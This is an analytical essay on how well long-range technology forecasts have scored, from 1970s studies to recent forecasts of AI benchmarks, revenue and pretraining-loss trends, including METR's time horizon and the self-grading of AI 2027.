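The most serious problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast predicted that in 1985 each of three sites for communicating with distant spacecraft would have two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna. The sites already had these antennas in 1972, so the graders recorded an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so most people would call the forecast fairly good. But it was graded a failure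 because the share had reached 55% in 1985, and the 30% rule allowed no date before the middle of 1986.

Her largest recorded error, 42 years, has a similar cause. Gordon and Helmer expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, and the graders counted the bazooka, which dates from 1942, as that weapon. Gordon and Helmer presumably knew about the bazooka and meant something else.

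Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but checked only 435, because they ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence. The success rate for all 761 could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if every unchecked forecast was wrong, to 63%, if every one was right. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are easy to check may well differ in accuracy from the rest.

### Military forecasts for 2020

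Kott and Perconti searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article, a US Army project and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, each skipping those outside their expertise.

A forecast counted as right if someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and proved it in tests, put it on sale or begun using it, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and most gave half credit to the prediction that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors.

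The average mark was 0.76, and 81% of the statements scored at least half. Forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright likewise found that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best on computers and communication, and Fye and colleagues found a similar pattern. This is probably the most consistent result in these collections, though the forecasts about computers may simply have been easier to get right.

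Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. This is a very weak test, because a 1970 prediction that fusion power stations would be running by 1990 would pass it.

Some of the 81 statements were also easy to get right, such as the prediction that soldiers would make wide use of computers on the battlefield. Others nearly contradict each other. One writer expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another said that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, so at least one of them was very likely to be right. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count the important technologies that all five sources failed to predict. An army that prepared for everything on the list could still lose to an enemy that had one of these technologies.

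### Why the success rates differ

The gap between 14% and 35% is harder to explain, because Mullins worked on both studies and used the same 30% rule. Her sample included forecasts about population and economics, but the technology forecasts in it succeeded 37% of the time, so the difference in subject can't explain the gap. Her sample also included longer-range forecasts, which were allowed wider margins of error, but the success rate was still 33% for forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead, the range that Fye and colleagues covered.

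That leaves the choice of documents as the most likely explanation. Muehlhauser looked for careful forecasters, whereas Fye and colleagues drew on a broader mix. If so, the 35% figure reflects serious official studies and the 14% figure reflects what people ordinarily publish. The guess is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by grading both kinds of document side by side.

Kott and Perconti's 76% is higher mostly because their rules were easier to satisfy. A technology that arrived ten years early counted as a success under their rules but would have counted as a failure under the 30% rule. They also required only that a system exist somewhere, not that it be widely adopted.

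The two teams also handled hedged statements differently. When a writer said a technology was possible by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti counted this as a prediction that it *would* be available. Mullins excluded statements that something "may" or "could" happen. She treated "likely", "probably" and "will" as the same prediction, so forecasters got no credit for distinguishing a 65% chance from a 95% chance.

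The choice of graders may also have affected the scores. Kott was chief scientist of the Army's research laboratory and Perconti was its director, and they concluded that such forecasts can help managers decide what long-term research to fund. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving more weight to those they thought knew the field best. Their graders understood the technology much better than a contractor searching the web would, but had spent their careers developing it, which could have made them grade generously.

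A stricter rule can produce a very low success rate. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. Some of the other 36 may well exist as working products, and Kott and Perconti would have marked those as correct.

### Did long-range forecasters do worse than chance?

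Whether people would have done better than 14% by picking dates at random depends on how those dates are chosen.

Mullins imagined someone who predicts an event between 1 and 36 years ahead, when the event is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years. She got 59 by adding the longest horizon in her sample, 36 years, to the largest error left after she removed twelve outliers, 23 years. If the guess is t years ahead, the 30% rule accepts the predicted year plus 0.3t years on each side, so the chance of success is

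(1 + 0.6t) / 59

The success rate expected by chance is 12% at ten years, 22% at twenty and 32% at thirty, and it averages 21% over all 36 horizons. It averages about 17% between 11 and 20 years, so by this standard the forecasters with a 14% success rate did slightly worse than chance.

But nobody has shown that long-range forecasters did worse than chance. The 59 years come from one sample of forecasts. If the event could happen at any time in the next hundred years, the random guesser's success rate at 11 to 20 years falls to about 10%, and the same forecasters beat it. Some predicted events, such as humans hibernating for months, may never happen, in which case no guess would succeed.

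Mullins made the opposite claim, that every method did better than a random guess, but her results don't show that either. After she removed the outliers, expert judgement succeeded 17% of the time, which is below her own figure of 21% for a random guess. She concluded that all the methods were better than guessing because her tests found none that was significantly worse, but a method can pass that test and still be no better than guessing.

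Trends and models beat 21% by a wide margin. But the 21% average includes horizons of one to nine years, and all of her forecasts were for ten years or more. Her formula gives an average of 25% for horizons of 10 to 36 years, so the 31% for games and scenarios is no longer clearly better than guessing.

Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy that he didn't find the random-guess models in either study convincing. One objection is that many of the forecasts weren't about when an event would happen. Picking a random date can't produce a guess about, for example, whether the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000.

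### Muehlhauser's obstacles

After looking at these studies and others, Muehlhauser concluded that he could learn little of value from old long-range forecasts. He gave seven reasons.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge clearly. Gordon and Helmer predicted that between 1971 and 1991 people would be using a central store of data "with wide access". If the internet counts as a central store, the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

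Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the records needed to check them. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Mullins's researchers found two sources, but neither gave a count for 2000, so they had to estimate the number from other years. A city's population also depends on where one draws its boundary.

Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and the words they used instead are easily misread. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success in 1961. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy apparently took them as encouragement.

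I think the lack of a baseline is the more serious problem because it affects almost every forecast. Researchers can exclude vague statements, but without a baseline they can't tell whether 35% is good.

Muehlhauser gives three more reasons. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies later checked the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to fear being wrong. Methods were not randomly assigned to forecasters, so a method may look good only because able people used it or applied it to easy subjects. And the old forecasts may differ too much from today's to be a guide. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff know Tetlock's findings and have practised calibration, which should help them, but they write their questions quickly and often have no base rate to start from.

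These are reasons to distrust both the low and the high headline success rates, but they don't show that long-range forecasting fails. Neither the 14% nor the 76% is a reliable basis for dismissing or defending a forecast for 2045.

### What a better study would need

Muehlhauser's ideal is a series of experiments that begin before anyone knows the answers. Researchers would write questions with a fixed set of possible answers and name the source or judge that will settle each one. They would randomly assign forecasters to different methods, ask them for probabilities, and pay them according to a proper scoring rule. At the outset, the researchers would also record predictions for the same questions from a trend line and a poll of educated non-experts.

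The study would need about 370 independent questions for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between methods that succeed 35% and 45% of the time, and more if some questions overlapped. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* project had several of these features, but its results for 25-year forecasts cover only nuclear weapons and borders.

The main drawback is that each result takes ten years or more. In the meantime, researchers could add baselines to the old collections wherever records allow. Almost a third of Mullins's forecasts concern population and employment. For many of these, researchers could extrapolate from the figures available when the forecast was made and check whether the extrapolation or the forecast came closer. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's analysis but thought her data might be useful for this sort of regrading.

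## When trends break

More than half of the quantitative trend forecasts in Mullins's collection failed. Strict grading explains some of the failures, but trends also stop or change speed. A technology may be close to a limit that its past measurements don't show, or a new method may speed up its progress, as has happened in AI since 2024.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Technologies with a ceiling often improve along an S-curve. The simplest version is logistic growth:

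yearly growth = r x (1 − x/L)

where x is the current level, L is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Exponential growth would be rx, so the bracket gives the ratio between the two. At 1% of the ceiling, logistic growth runs at 99% of the exponential rate. At 10% it runs at 90%, and halfway to the ceiling it runs at half.

Suppose a technology starts at 1% of its ceiling and doubles about every two years, and a forecaster assumes that the doubling will continue.

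| Years from the start | Actual level, as a share of the ceiling | Her forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 10% | 11% |
| 13 | 50% | 99% |
| 20 | 90% | 891% |

Seven years of nearly perfect forecasts will probably make the forecaster more confident. Six years later her forecast is twice the actual value, and by year 20 it is ten times the actual value.

The forecaster can't easily find the ceiling by fitting a curve, either. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the technology would start at 0.1% of it instead of 1%, and grow at 99.9% of the exponential rate instead of 99%. With an exponential rate of 35% a year, that is a difference of about 0.3 percentage points, far too small to see in data as noisy as solar prices. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when only the left side of an S-curve is available, small differences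 in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. She has to learn about the ceiling from something else, such as the physics of the device or the reasons people buy it.

### What Toffler, Kurzweil and Dixon missed

In *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler listed the top speeds people had reached: 100 mph in the 1880s, 400 mph in 1938, 800 mph by 1958, 4,000 mph soon afterwards and 18,000 mph in orbit. According to Luu, Toffler invited readers to extrapolate from these figures, on the grounds that technology makes more technology possible. But airliners still fly at under 600 mph, and Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003.

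An aeronautical engineer in 1970 could have seen that the figures on Toffler's list came from different machines, including trains, aeroplanes and spacecraft, each with its own limits. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube. Doubling an aeroplane's speed takes about eight times the power, even without the extra drag near the speed of sound. Spacecraft avoid the drag, but gravity fixes the speed of a low orbit at about 17,500 mph, and at about 25,000 mph a craft leaves Earth. Going faster than orbital speed is of little use for travel between two places on Earth, so the last figure on the list was already close to a limit.

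Ray Kurzweil's forecast of doubly exponential growth in computing had a problem with the data as well as the mechanism. According to Luu, one of Kurzweil's charts combined several points from the silicon era with a single much older one, and he seems to have fitted a cubic curve to them on a logarithmic scale. (This objection doesn't apply to his chart of 49 machines, which included many from before silicon.)

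One old data point can change a forecast considerably, as an invented example shows. If the speed of chips rose tenfold between 1980 and 1990 and tenfold again by 2000, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts another hundredfold rise by 2020. Someone might then add a machine from 1950 that contained no silicon chips and was a thousand times slower than the line would suggest. A cubic curve through all four points predicts a rise of about 1,600-fold between 2000 and 2020, which makes the forecast for chip speed in 2020 about 16 times higher.

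Engineers had a specific reason to expect slower gains in speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when designers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. The power a transistor uses is roughly

power = C V² f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Shrinking every dimension by 30% multiplies C and V by 0.7 and lets the transistor switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power use falls by half, and so does its area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, run 40% faster and give off no more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

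It ended in the mid-2000s because transistors leak too much current when the voltage gets very low. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking the transistors and running them 40% faster doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Chipmakers kept adding transistors, but they could no longer raise clock speeds much. Luu recalls that engineers widely expected this when Kurzweil was writing, and that it came up in undergraduate classes. They also knew that the wires between transistors don't get faster as the wires shrink, so wire delays would increasingly limit speed. Luu remembers that the data had curved upward for a while because companies were racing to beat the industry's roadmap, and that engineers didn't expect that to last.

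After Dennard scaling ended, computing still got much cheaper for work that many processors can share, including most AI. But the end of Dennard scaling removed a major reason to expect progress in computing to keep accelerating.

Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy had a similar fault. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rise at 0.3 years per year worldwide, 0.2 in the United States and only 0.1 in its longer-lived groups. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths, as poorer countries caught up with richer ones. The longest-lived groups were a better guide to how fast life expectancy would rise after that. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

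Patrick Dixon predicted that cheaper phone lines would mean far more of them in every home by 2005. A telecoms engineer in 1998 could have tested that reasoning by asking what people wanted extra lines for. Many wanted one for a modem or fax machine, because going online tied up the phone. But phone companies were already testing DSL, which carries data over an ordinary line while someone is talking on it. Cheaper communication was therefore likely to mean more capacity on each line rather than more lines.

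Dixon also got some predictions right for the wrong reasons. He expected careful people to back up their files online because backing up a 2-gigabyte disk would take thousands of floppy disks. Luu points out that 100-megabyte Zip disks were already common, and 20 of them would have been enough. People chose online backup because it was more convenient.

It's much easier to identify the mechanism that mattered once the trend has ended. Knowing about a limit can also mislead forecasters. Michio Kaku expected chipmakers to reach the limit of printing circuits with ultraviolet light, and then to need computers based on light, molecules or DNA. Instead, chipmakers found ways to use shorter ultraviolet wavelengths and kept using silicon. Energy modellers made a similar mistake when they assumed the cost of solar power couldn't fall below a certain level. A forecaster who names a limit should also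 explain why engineers won't get around it.

### METR's time horizon

Some of the best-known trends in AI have broken upward. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

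OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and it doesn't imply an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170:

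| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the top right figure includes the old results for those models. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

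Some of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But even with the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is much shorter than the long-run figure, so the new tasks can't explain all of the speed-up.

The measure is also least precise for the best models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left to show where it would fail. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of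 the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

Real work is usually messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in one widely used benchmark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR based its estimates of how long the tasks take humans on a small and biased sample.

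OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of AI agents on research tasks inside the company rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below 12 hours, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months. The technologist Ramez Naam, who doubted around 2014 that AI was moving towards general ability, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. The time horizon is therefore better evidence that AI is improving quickly than of how long a task people can safely give it.

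### The capability index and pretraining loss

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to avoid relying on a single set of tasks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the number of benchmarks at 37. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. In September, it had reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

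A year before Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, according to the data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If the index hasn't been rescaled since, the trend predicted about 168, so the new score is 6 points above the trend. But Gemini's score had an uncertainty interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If its true score was at the top of that range, the gap is less than 2 points. The new score is uncertain too, so the comparison suggests that progress has sped up again but doesn't prove it.

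A much sharper break appeared in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave that token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%, while a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

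OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate.

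This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage where models learn to solve problems and write code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures for two OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the capability index and o1 scored 142.5. The old rate of 0.022 a year therefore badly understates how much OpenAI's models improved before 2026.

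The new rate can't last either. At that rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, and the model would then predict every token with certainty. OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss can go, but expects measured progress to slow as the loss approaches its minimum.

### Telling a break from noise

One surprising result is rarely enough to show that a trend has broken. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have risen from 6 hours to about 7.3 in that time. If it were doubling every three months, it would have reached about 9.5. Both figures are well inside the Opus 4.6 estimate's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the result is consistent with either trend.

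A line with a bend can always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, as a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out, so a better fit isn't enough to show that the trend has broken. Hindcasts are a better test because they fit each line to earlier data and check it against later data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures of AI progress, comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted the next six months. For the capability index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the most accurate predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't give a precise growth rate.

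The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't focused their training on that kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch's result is good evidence of a break in those fields, but it can't show how much progress in other skills has sped up.

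A break can also look more general than it is because these trends follow whichever company is ahead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the index by company and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, probably when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Someone who looked only at the overall record might see two accelerations and expect a third.

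METR explains Anthropic's acceleration differently. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied the company's internal data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that figure very uncertain and acknowledged that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily decide between the two explanations.

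The size of a break matters less than its type. If Fable 5.2's extra 6 points were a one-off jump, the index should go back to rising by 14 points a year and reach 216 in three years. If the trend has steepened to 20 points a year, the index should reach 234 in the same period. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could support a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the scores of its unreleased models rule that out.

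The main worry about the pretraining loss is how it was measured. Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss 5% higher, about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A real improvement of 0.05 would then not show up in the loss, and progress before 2026 would look too slow. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The change of tokens in 2024 could exaggerate the contrast between earlier and later progress, but it can't explain a steep fall that began two years later.

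### Were there signs in advance?

The time horizon data contained an early hint of a faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original 2025 report already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024. That estimate came from only six data points, so a careful forecaster would have given it some weight but not relied on it. The faster trend was clearer by January 2026, but by then it had been under way for more than a year. METR pointed out in July 2026 that such measures always lag, because nobody can measure a capability until a model has it.

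Knowing the cause could have given an earlier warning. OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model in 2024 showed competitors that the method worked. If nostalgebraist is right, someone who understood why OpenAI had sped up could have expected Anthropic to do the same later.

The slowdown in pretraining also looked temporary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, reported that GPT-5 had used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI was short of chips. The next full step up in scale would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of the year, and the company needed many of the rest to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers at Epoch expected GPT-6 to resume the old trend once companies had built more data centres.

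gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this delay largely explains the break of 2026. OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research.

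But in late 2025 other people took the same pause as evidence that larger models were no longer worthwhile, and GPT-4.5's disappointing results seemed to support them. To choose between the two views, a forecaster had to judge whether OpenAI had run out of chips or out of useful things to do with them. Even if she chose correctly, she couldn't have predicted a sevenfold change in the loss, because OpenAI published the figures only afterward.

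## How forecasts of AI made since 2022 have scored

Most people who forecast AI between 2022 and early 2026 expected it to improve more slowly than it did. They made their forecasts before the faster trends were clear, and mostly looked a few months to three years ahead. Unlike Toffler or Kurzweil, they usually gave numbers and dates, so a grader rarely has to guess what they meant.

### The 2022 tournament

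The 2022 tournament on extinction risks also included many questions with nearer dates. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate. They answered 172 questions in all, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

One was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to Gizmodo, the experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, which works out to these Brier scores:

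superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two groups' scores look similar, although the experts thought the medal almost four times as likely as the other group did. A logarithmic score separates the groups more clearly, with a penalty of 2.5 for the experts and 3.8 for the other group, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%.

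A well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally give 2.3% to something that happens, about once in every 43 such forecasts. But both groups also gave low probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
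| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores together. Both groups probably made one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, though the experts' was smaller. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

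Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Because the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

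Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the institute found only weak evidence that the medians beat "nothing changes" and none that they beat the trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do worse than "nothing changes" on average and still be a better guide to AI. On the olympiad question, for example, that baseline would have meant forecasting no gold medal at all.

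Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to their beliefs about extinction by 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. In an analysis written with the survey's organisers, Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior, with strong views. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

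| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
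| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(AI Digest added some of the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, so early respondents may have worked from lower ones.)

Epoch concluded that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks. They were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Epoch later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which weakens its conclusion for that benchmark. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents apparently didn't extend the existing trend and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

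A good median forecast can also conceal careless individual ones. Some people forecast an average RE-Bench score above the highest possible, which is about 1.82.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half over a single year. Part of the error came from the survey, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of those who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in one year, which few people expected.

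Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score is

(0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

or slightly worse than saying 50% each time. A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Forecasters had to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology.

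People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the tournament, short-range results provided little basis for choosing between long-range views.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. Its overall estimate was that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

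That figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. They considered computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI systems can do, and didn't want it to make up almost half of the result. That reason is sensible, and it's reassuring that the choice lowered their own grade.

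The choice matters when someone uses the figure to adjust a date. If the scenario puts an event 24 months after publication, the event would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. The AI Digest respondents were also too optimistic about this benchmark. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

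The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast counts. The time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the authors' original graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace they say their model implied at that speed of progress. Another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, fell behind the forecast mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The 65% therefore reflects the authors' revised opinion as well as measured progress.

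They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. The scenario described AI assistants that could order a meal but struggled to attract users, which fits the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025. One long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it, and they admitted the prediction was easy. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, but now put its lead at no more than two months. One reader complained that they hadn't said which company was ahead, so nobody could check that grade.

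### The LEAP panel and the Millennium Prize

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of its 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000.

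In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The 60% forecast looks good beside this result, but the experts had also given probabilities for earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports these probabilities, collected between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The last column shows how each median will score if the solution counts.

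| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 |

The solution came about a year after the survey, so the 10% figure is the fairest one to judge. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and knowing the field doesn't seem to have helped the typical expert.

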